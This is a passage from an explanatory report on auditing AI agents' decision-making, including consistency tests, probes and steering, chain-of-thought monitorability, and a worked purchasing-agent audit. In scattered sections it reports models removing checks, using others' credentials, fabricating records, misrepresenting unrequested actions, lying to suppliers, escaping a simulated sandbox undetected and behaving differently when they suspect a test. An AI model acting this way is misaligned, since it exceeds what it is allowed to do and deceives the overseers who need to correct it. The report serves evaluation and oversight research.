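| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A third portfolio, worse than both others, joins the menu | The odds between the first two stay the same | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

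Every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at least 0.957 on transitivity. But Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and averaged the results before they looked for cycles, so an auditor who asks each question only once may find more cycles. The choices that lowered the reflexivity scores did no harm, because A and B were the same portfolio.

Most models also scored poorly on the last test (which differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom). For this test, the score is

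2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the gap between the two scores, at a temperature of 1. If a third portfolio narrows the gap from 10 to 8, the result is only 0.24, although the model still chooses its favourite more than 99.9% of the time. If the gap narrows from 0.5 to 0.3, the result is 0.90, although the favourite's share falls from 62% to 57%. The test therefore penalises models with large gaps, even when their choices hardly change.

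Among the seven open models, those whose scores responded more strongly to differences in value nearly always did worse on this test, which suggests that this responsiveness contributes to the failures. Buchanan and Foster instead link the failures to sensitivity to position, since models that treated identical portfolios very differently also tended to do badly. Both explanations may be partly right. An auditor should report how many choices changed as well as how far the odds moved.

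### Risk aversion, measured and installed

To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers fitted this utility function to each model:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model is risk-averse. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. An agent with a β of 0.0053 is indifferent between them. A lower β favours the riskier portfolio and a higher one the safer.

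All 12 models were risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Qwen3 14B, at the low end, would take the riskier portfolio in this example, and Ministral 3 8B, at the high end, would take the safer one.

However, how risk-averse the models were depended on the wording. When Buchanan and Foster put the same numbers in a compact list or used more neutral verbs, Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, enough to make it switch to the riskier portfolio. Llama 3.1 8B's β ranged from 0.0002 to 0.009 over the three wordings, slightly wider than the range across the 12 models. The finding that models tend to be risk-averse is fairly solid, but a single estimate of a given model's risk aversion may reflect the prompt's wording as much as the model.

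A developer can also train a model towards a chosen β. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards two values: 0.0001, which is almost neutral to risk, and 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the score gap that the target utility implied, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its own gap closer to that target. On new pairs, the copies had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively.

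The copies also did well on most of the six tests, but their training included penalties for favouring a position, forming cycles and reacting to a third portfolio. An earlier copy, trained towards the almost neutral target mainly by matching gaps, scored 0.36 on independence of irrelevant alternatives, compared with 0.95 for the copy trained with the penalties. A developer who installs a risk attitude therefore can't assume that the other kinds of consistency will follow. The experiment didn't test whether a copy trained on portfolios would take the same risks with a client's train tickets.

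### Does a one-letter answer describe a model that reasons?

Most agents reason before they act. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and measured the scores of the final letter:

| Model | β, direct answer | β, after reasoning | Chance of choosing the first of two equally good options, direct answer | The same, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
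| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.005 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.006 | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.010 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.003 | 0.004 | 58% | 24% |

(The last two columns convert their estimates of position bias into probabilities.) All four stayed risk-averse, but reasoning changed β by about a quarter to a half and strengthened the effect of position. A model's one-letter answers are therefore at best a rough guide to how it chooses after reasoning.

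The final score also measures something different once a model has reasoned. If the model has just written "the flexible ticket is safer, so I'll take that", the score for the answer letter mostly shows how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. The uncertainty is in which conclusion it would write on another run. Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in two models' stated probabilities came from differences between pieces of reasoning. Even with access to the scores, an auditor of a reasoning model should generate the reasoning many times and record the choice each time.

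One-letter scores still show what a model favours by default when it answers immediately and its instructions leave the choice open, and Buchanan and Foster set out to measure only that. But these were small models prompted to explain themselves. Models trained to reason may behave differently, as the payoff-maximising choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 suggest.

### Reading preferences from activations

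Researchers read activations with a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, let two open models choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. They fitted a utility to each task, as in *Utility Engineering*, and trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations at the end of the task description.

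For new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of Google's Gemma 3 27B and at 0.94 with those of Qwen3.5 122B. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the probe's training data included no tasks on the same topic.

A high correlation doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. An agent's activations might contain a ticket's colour because the colour was in the text, even if colour never affects what the agent buys. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of emotions, notes that an accurate probe establishes that information is present, but not that altering the activations will alter the output. To establish that, researchers have to intervene on the activations and check whether the output changes.

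In one of three checks, Gilg and colleagues compared their probe with one trained on a separate program that only represents the meaning of texts. Their probe predicted preferences better, so it was picking up more than the subject of each task.

They then tested whether changing the model's preferences changed the probe's output. Under Gemma's default role, its probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to be evil, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. The text program's probe scored harmful tasks lower in both roles.

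Finally, the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly, a technique called steering. They pushed the activations along the direction defined by the probe's weights while Gemma read one task, and in the opposite direction while it read the other. Gemma chose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on which way they pushed. A push of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

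The same methods did not produce this effect in Qwen, even though its probe was more accurate than Gemma's. Qwen might use the information in a more complicated way, or the probe might have found only a by-product of the choice. Even within Gemma, the probe predicted new cases best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. An auditor who chose the layer with the most accurate probe would have missed the best place to intervene. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests for the same mismatch in how a model weighs the near future against the distant one.

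Successful steering shows that a direction can control a model's choices, but not that it normally does, because strong steering may create activations that never occur in ordinary use. Copying activations from one real run into another is a more natural intervention. Gilg and colleagues did this and found that activations in the middle layers at the end of the prompt had an important effect on the choice.

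### Risk attitudes and beliefs

Steering can also change how a model gambles. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes altering the risk preferences of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers derived one direction from the difference between the model's activations for words about risk and words about safety. For two others, they first measured the model's attitude to risk from its choices between gambles, then looked for activations that matched. They tested all three on four classic gambles. (The fear and anger that Tak and colleagues induced in a small model changed its gambling in a similar way.)

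Beliefs and preferences can be hard to separate inside a model. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on preferences, yet it also distinguished true statements from false ones, with average scores 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. They cite a 2025 study by Yi-Long Lu and colleagues in which a single direction in a smaller Qwen model controlled choices about both value and truth. If an auditor pushes along such a direction and the agent switches to the flexible ticket, the push may have changed how much the agent wants to avoid a loss or how likely it thinks the meeting is to move.

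A probe also doesn't solve the problem of opposite goals. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to utilities inferred from choices, which assumes that the model chooses what it prefers. If an agent wanted to waste money but always failed, the same method would label the probe's direction backwards, scoring saving money as what the agent prefers.

An auditor also cannot assume that a probe works in every role. The predictions of a probe trained on Gemma's default role had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil role's preferences. That is low, but the two roles' preferences had a correlation of −0.15, so the probe did more than predict the default role's choices. A probe trained on the ordinary Qwen model was almost useless on a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

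### What written reasoning adds

Two agents might both buy the flexible ticket, one after writing that the organiser has moved three of the last ten meetings, and the other after writing that the seller's website recommends it. Their written reasoning suggests what each would do if the organiser had never moved a meeting. It may also reveal a misread menu or a mistaken sum. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that reading a model's reasoning (its "chain of thought") can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and outputs.

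*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the source of that conclusion, proposes several kinds of test for how much the reasoning reveals. One is to change something in the situation and check whether a reader of the reasoning can detect the change's influence. For example, an auditor could add a commission to one hotel's listing. If the agent then switches to that hotel but its reasoning mentions only the location, the reasoning has left out the cause.

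As with activations, the written reasoning may not have determined the choice. In the informal test of Newcomb's problem, Grok's calculations favoured taking two boxes, but it took one. An auditor could test whether an agent relies on its reasoning by editing that reasoning. If the agent has written that the meeting has a 20% chance of moving, the auditor could change this to 5% and let the agent continue. At 5% the fixed ticket is cheaper on average, so an agent that relies on its written estimate should now buy it.

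Outsiders often can't read the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users only summaries. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, but several of its models, including Fable and Mythos, leave the reasoning out by default. A summary might omit the sentence that explains a purchase, so an outside auditor may need the developer's cooperation.

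### Reasoning that models don't write down

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called written reasoning a useful but possibly fragile source of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of models before their release, finds that several properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening.

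One of them is the need to write reasoning down at all. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results of the institute's tests of models on maths problems without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

These times are estimates of difficulty, and maths problems differ from travel bookings. But most of the choices in rationality experiments would take a person far less than 40 minutes. A model that can solve such hard problems without writing could probably compare the average cost of two tickets that way too. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the model didn't make the comparison just because it is missing from the written reasoning. Written reasoning should remain more informative for tasks that are too long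 or difficult for a model to do without it.

The trend seems to come partly from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, finds that models reason better without writing when pre-training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence linking text prediction to reasoning without writing and asks all leading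 developers to publish their figures.

Training can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes, including rewards that don't match what developers want and grading that unintentionally takes the reasoning into account.

Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. It helped all three of the models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, each for a different reason. It also made the reasoning of ordinary models more useful for predicting unsafe answers. Still, reasoning can predict an answer without explaining it. An auditor who reads "I'll buy the flexible ticket" can predict the purchase, but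 can't tell whether the agent was thinking of the client's meeting or the seller's commission.

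## How to audit a system across contexts

Suppose a chain of dental clinics wants an AI agent to order its supplies and arrange its repairs. The agent did well in a demonstration, and the clinics want to know whether it will spend their money sensibly on purchases that nobody has thought of yet. Neither its written reasoning nor any single kind of test can settle this, so an auditor has to combine several kinds of test.

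### Before the first test

The auditor and the clinics first agree on a standard and write it down before they see any results, because almost any choice looks rational under some standard. Under theirs, the agent should achieve the lowest average cost, including the cost of delays, while following two norms of a buyer's role. It must use approved suppliers, and it must ask a manager before it spends more than $1,000.

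Next, the auditor defines what the audit covers. Dong and colleagues found that changing the software around a model often changed the model's priorities, so the auditor records the model's version, instructions, tools, sampling settings and role, and tests that combination rather than the model alone.

Next, the auditor has to sample the contexts, because eight types of purchase, two levels of urgency, four clinics, three styles of request and two orders of the options already make 384 combinations. The best source is real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how a developer can take conversations from a recent deployment, remove the identifying details and have a new model answer them before its release. The clinics can do the same with last year's purchase requests. An outside auditor without such records could start from public conversations,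 but OpenAI warns that older ones may not reveal current failures because people now use AI differently.

Most requests in a random sample from the clinics would be for gloves and paper, so the auditor takes the same number of requests of each type and corrects for the real proportions later.

### Pairs that should agree and problems that tell agents apart

Most of the tests are matched pairs, which are two versions of one purchase that call for the same choice. For example, the auditor describes a glove supplier as delivering on time nine times out of ten in one version and as delivering late one time in ten in the other. In half of the pairs, the auditor also swaps the order of the suppliers. One supplier must be clearly better, because an agent can switch between two equally good ones without doing any harm.

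An agent that always orders from a supplier called Apex would pass every such pair. The auditor therefore adds pairs in which a relevant change, such as Apex doubling its prices, should change the agent's choice.

Signature tests then show which kind of rationality the agent's choices fit. Suppose contractor X charges $900 to repair a steriliser. Contractor Y charges $600, but there is a 20% chance that the clinic will need a second visit for another $1,000, so Y costs $800 on average. In another version of the problem the chance is 1%, and Y costs $610 on average.

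| Kind of agent | 20% chance of a second visit | 1% chance of a second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises the average cost | Y | Y |
| Moderately risk-averse | X | Y |
| Prepares for the worst case | X | X |
| Takes the first quote under $1,000 | Whichever comes first | Whichever comes first |

The auditor needs a few dozen problems, with different prices and equipment, to judge the agent. With only two, an agent that chose at random would match one of the first three rows most of the time.

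### Twelve reversals in 200 pairs

The auditor writes 200 matched pairs, each about a different purchase, and the agent reverses its choice in 12 of them. That is a rate of 6%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/200) ≈ 0.033

so the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor had taken 20 purchases and reworded each one ten times, pairs about the same purchase would tend to give the same result. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 200 pairs would be worth only about 71 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 5.5 points.

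Some of the 12 reversals may be due to chance rather than wording. An agent that picks the better supplier 97% of the time will disagree with itself in 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8% of pairs even if both versions are identical. So the auditor also runs one version of each purchase twice. Suppose this produces four reversals in 200. Rewording then adds four percentage points to the reversal rate, with a margin of error of almost four points, which is weak evidence that wording matters.

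The results look very different when the auditor separates the contexts:

| Context | Reversals in 40 pairs | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves and masks | 1 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 13% |
| Office supplies | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Cleaning products | 1 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 13% |
| Dental equipment | 1 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 13% |
| Urgent repairs | 9 | 22.5% | 12% to 38% |

The ranges come from a variant of the formula that works better for small samples. If all five contexts had the same true rate, fewer than one in 1,000 audits would find nine of the 12 reversals in a single context. The pooled rate of 6% doesn't match the rate in any context. It also doesn't apply to the agent's real work, because the auditor chose equal numbers from each type. If urgent repairs make up 5% of purchases, the overall rate is about 3%, and if they make up half, it is about 12%.

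The auditor still doesn't know whether the agent has trouble with repairs or with urgency, so the next step is to test each separately. If 40 new pairs about routine repairs produce one reversal and 40 about urgent office supplies produce eight, urgency seems to be the cause.

The auditor needs to test this explanation on a context that was not used to find it. The auditor held back waste collection from the start, and now forecasts reversals there in about 20% of urgent pairs and 2% of routine ones. If reversals occur in seven of 40 urgent pairs and one of 40 routine pairs, the explanation passes. If the forecast fails, the auditor has a list of good and bad contexts but no basis for predicting how the system will do in a new one.

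Auditors should also compare the 20% rate with how the clinics' own staff and other models do on the same tests. The staff reverse in two of the 40 urgent pairs (5%), so the agent is worse at this than the people it would replace. Testing other models would show whether the clinics could avoid the fault by buying a different one, or would need another remedy because all the models share it.

### No violations in 300 trials

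The agent's record on spending limits looks better. In 300 independent trials that gave it a reason to exceed $1,000, such as a manager who was slow to reply, it asked every time. But an agent that breaks the rule 1% of the time would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing all 300 trials without a violation. The auditor can therefore rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself, which would mean about 20 violations a year if the clinics place 2,000 such orders.

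TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes a similar warning from Gray Swan, a security company that measures how often agents cheat on tasks. The lowest rate in its tests was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, but agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so even small rates add up.

The audit report should give the results for each context with their ranges, the signature tests, the worst context, and the answers that the auditor left out. Omitting answers can change a result a great deal. In a UK test that 凤凰网科技 describes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped without an alarm in about 16% of all runs there. Both rates are useful, since a reader may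 want to know how often the model succeeds when it tries or how often it escapes overall.

With this profile, the clinics could let the agent order routine supplies on its own and require approval for urgent orders, a distinction they could not have drawn from a single consistency score of 94%.

### Report cards

An auditor can take some tests from existing work. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 elements, ranging from arithmetic and transitivity to strategy in games and fair ways of combining votes. It includes 24,500 multiple-choice questions covering 49 of these elements, sorted by subject and difficulty. The user chooses which elements, subjects and difficulty levels count, and gets a "report card" for those. The clinics could select single-agent decisions about medicine and leave out auctions. A user who wants to simulate human buyers could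 choose to reward human-like mistakes.

In these now-dated results, GPT-4 Turbo was the best of 14 models, but it scored only a third of the way from random guessing to perfect answers and did no better than guessing on the hardest questions.

Two of STEER's scores are still good ideas. One is a model's accuracy in its worst subject. Leyton-Brown's talk about the project, *Rationality Report Cards*, gives an example of why this matters. GPT-4 Turbo correctly compared two slot machines by their expected profit. It then had to choose between a salary of $96,480 and one of $88,973 with a 95.24% chance of a $7,047 bonus. It calculated that the second was worth $95,684.56 but recommended it anyway. It consistently struggled with problems about jobs, which an average over casinos and jobs would have hidden. The worst score needs careful reading because the lowest of several noisy results is partly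 bad luck. If an agent's true accuracy is 94% in all five contexts and the auditor asks 40 questions in each, its lowest score will be about 90% on average.

The other idea is to check whether a model that passes an advanced test also passes the simpler tests it builds on. Raman and colleagues found that models did better at finding equilibria in games than at repeatedly eliminating inferior moves, which is a simpler way to find some of those equilibria. They concluded that their equilibrium test was at fault because it included too few games that can be solved by elimination.

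STEER's answer key follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and, where these leave the answer open, assumes a risk-neutral agent, so it would mark a cautious buyer wrong. Raman and colleagues say they chose this key because it is an easily understood reference point, not because it is always right. They had no human scores for comparison, and GPT-4 Turbo generated the questions on which it ranked first. Most importantly for the clinics, a multiple-choice exam doesn't show what an agent will do when it has tools and a budget.

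*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (September 2025) covers psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour, and compares models with human results from earlier studies. In its games, copies of the same model play one another. Most models scored lower than people in these games, except in those of cooperation and coordination, where they scored higher.

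The benchmark's breadth makes its overall results hard to interpret. Several of its questionnaires ask a model to rate itself, for example on how much it enjoys hard thinking or how rationally it decides. All the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves, but Blandfort and Pawar's results give little reason to trust such self-descriptions. The benchmark also applies different standards in different parts. It scores defection as rational in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but in an endlessly repeated one it rewards the players for reaching a good joint result. Each choice is defensible, but an average of the two would be hard to interpret, so an auditor should use only the parts that match the agreed standard.

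### Agents that audit agents

Automated auditing tools create scenarios as they go, rather than using questions written in advance as report cards do. Anthropic describes its tool Petri as an automated agent that tests a model in long conversations with simulated users and tools, then scores and summarises the model's behaviour. A researcher starts each conversation with a short "seed" instruction. For the clinics, a seed might describe a supplier who claims that a manager has already approved a $1,400 order by telephone.

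In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds with every model under test, producing 362 conversations per tested model. Three models, including one of the auditors, then judged the conversations. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that a nonprofit took over Petri's development in May. Petri now works with Bloom, which Anthropic describes as a tool for examining a few chosen behaviours in much more depth.

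OpenAI also has auditing agents, and gives them large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents found models that had used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user.

These tools are valuable in open settings because they find failures that nobody had listed, but they are much less suited to measuring how often failures happen. Anthropic points out that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparison, because their absolute level depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could provoke the behaviour. Petri also tests for misconduct such as deception and flattery, so an honest model with cyclical preferences could score very well. The clinics' auditor could use Petri to find awkward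 situations, then write matched pairs to measure how often the agent fails in them.

### Tests that random choice would pass

An agent can also pass because the test was too weak to catch it. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a consistency test by the share of randomly choosing buyers who would fail it. By this measure, the two holiday budgets that exposed an agent's contradictory purchases of hotel nights and tours make a weak test. A buyer who divides each week's $900 at random has a one-in-three chance each week of choosing a bundle that was also affordable in the other week. A contradiction requires this in both weeks, so only 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, of random buyers would fail. With 25 such pairs of budgets, about 95% would. Two budgets with the same relative prices have no power, because choices from them cannot contradict each other.

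The same calculation applies to other tests. An agent that compares three options in pairs and picks at random from each pair avoids a cycle 75% of the time.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, included a comparison with random choice in the test itself. Each of 39 models answered five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, in 161 rounds. In every round it had to pick one of 100 combinations of answers, under a constraint that worked like a budget. Seror measured how consistent each model's choices were, then calculated the same measure for many sets of random choices from the same menus. Two models were more consistent than 99% of the random sets, and another five were more consistent than 95%. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have beaten the 95% mark by luck. Seven is more than chance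 would explain, though one or two of them may have passed by luck. The other 32 models didn't necessarily choose at random, because the menus may have lacked the answers that a consistent model would otherwise have chosen.

A test with high power against random choice can still pass an agent that follows a crude rule, like spending half of every budget on each good. The auditor can check for this by running the whole audit on a program that chooses at random, one that takes the first option, and one that takes the lowest price. If the lowest-price program does as well as the agent on the glove problems, those problems don't show that the agent can weigh price against reliability.

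### When the right answer changes

Suppose the agent chooses contractor Y for routine steriliser repairs and contractor X for urgent ones. It may be minimising average cost in both contexts, even though it appears to avoid risk in the urgent one. A second visit may cost more when the repair is urgent, because the clinic has to close a room while it waits. If the closure costs $200, Y still has the lower average cost, at $840. The two contractors' average costs are equal when the closure costs $500, and X is cheaper when it costs $1,000, which raises Y's average to $1,000.

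The auditor has to state the cost of closure in the problem and work out the answer for each context beforehand, and do the same for each role. A buyer for an emergency clinic should pay more for speed than a buyer for a training laboratory, so a difference between those two roles isn't a failure. Both problems in a matched pair should use the same role, and comparisons between roles should use problems where the auditor has written down how the answer ought to change. An agent that gives the same answer in both roles might fail such a comparison.

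### Memorised answers, training and updates

*Rationality Check!* relies on published questionnaires, so models may recall the answers from training. An auditor can reduce this risk by changing the numbers in the questions. STEER's question templates leave blanks for the amounts, so software can produce as many new versions as the auditor wants. The auditor can also compare an agent's scores on famous problems with its scores on disguised ones, like the hotel-voucher version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent gets 95% of the famous problems right and 70% of the disguised ones, memory probably explains much of the difference.

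Developers may train a system on the test itself or on something very similar. If they trained it with the consistency penalty that Andrews proposed, a good score on budget problems would be much weaker evidence about anything else. Gray Swan notes in TechRadar that when training rewards a model for getting through a check, the model may find ways to satisfy the check while leaving the real work undone. The auditor should ask which tests the developer used in training and hold back whole kinds of problem, not just some of the questions. Once a developer has seen the results from a held-back context and corrected the agent, the next audit needs a new context.

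An update can make the whole profile outdated. When the clinics' supplier releases a new version of the model, the auditor should rerun the old pairs and add new ones. Two hundred pairs are barely enough to detect a doubling of the reversal rate from 6% to 12%, and smaller changes will go unnoticed. It is also unsafe to rerun only the tests that the old version failed, since Claude Opus 5.5 avoided its predecessor's price-fixing but still lied to suppliers.

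### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently because it thinks somebody is testing it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Considering that it might be in a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which a judge used readings from inside the model. The judge connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

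A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always make it look better than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

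Models' success depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told models about the test. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it substantially. The real situations were only roughly comparable with the test, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain, but this experiment doesn't depend on that comparison.

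The clinics' auditor could use this method by running the urgent pairs with three different notes: one that doesn't mention a test, one that says the test is about consistent choices, and one that says it is about resisting pushy sellers. If the reversal rate stays near 20% with all three, the system's guesses about the test's purpose probably don't explain the reversals.

More realistic tests also help. Petri 2.0 has a classifier that checks each message from the auditor model and asks for a rewrite if the message looks implausible. Together with better seeds, it reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, Anthropic thought this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane details, and some models missed them. So a lower rate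 of misconduct after such a change isn't evidence that a model behaves better.

Real materials can make a scenario more convincing than invented ones. When Anthropic gave auditor models real system prompts, tool definitions and code, a measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating in the audits did not change significantly. Scenarios need continual updating because one that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, as Infobae reports from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026).

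When an agent suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour becomes weaker evidence, because it may behave worse elsewhere. Its bad behaviour is less affected, because it shows what the agent will do in at least some situations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5, which had attacked a real software project, often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that the situation isn't real. If the purchasing agent overspends because it thinks the money is imaginary, it might later make the same mistake about real money.

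### Why no sample certifies an open setting

The limit of about 1% from 300 trials applies only to purchases that arise in the same way as those 300. For any finite list of tests, two agents could give the same answers on every test and opposite answers everywhere else. Random sampling avoids this problem when the auditor can draw from all the cases the agent will face, but in an open setting nobody has a list of those cases.

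A random sample often misses rare cases. A kind of purchase that makes up one order in 1,000 will be absent from a random sample of 300 orders 74% of the time. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If nine kinds of purchase appear once in 300 past orders, about 9/300, or 3%, of future orders will be of kinds that the sample lacks. This estimate assumes that next year's orders will resemble last year's. A new clinic, a shortage or a change in the law could make the true figure much higher.

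Other people can also change which cases the agent faces. If suppliers learn that it chooses badly under pressure, they can call every offer urgent. Its reversal rate across the year would then approach 20%, even though the agent hasn't changed and the audit measured every context correctly.

More testing reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, so the clinics should also limit what the agent may do. The agent may not recognise that a purchase is new, so ordinary software should check each order against the types the audit covered and send any other order to a manager. The managers' records of those orders can supply the contexts for the next audit.
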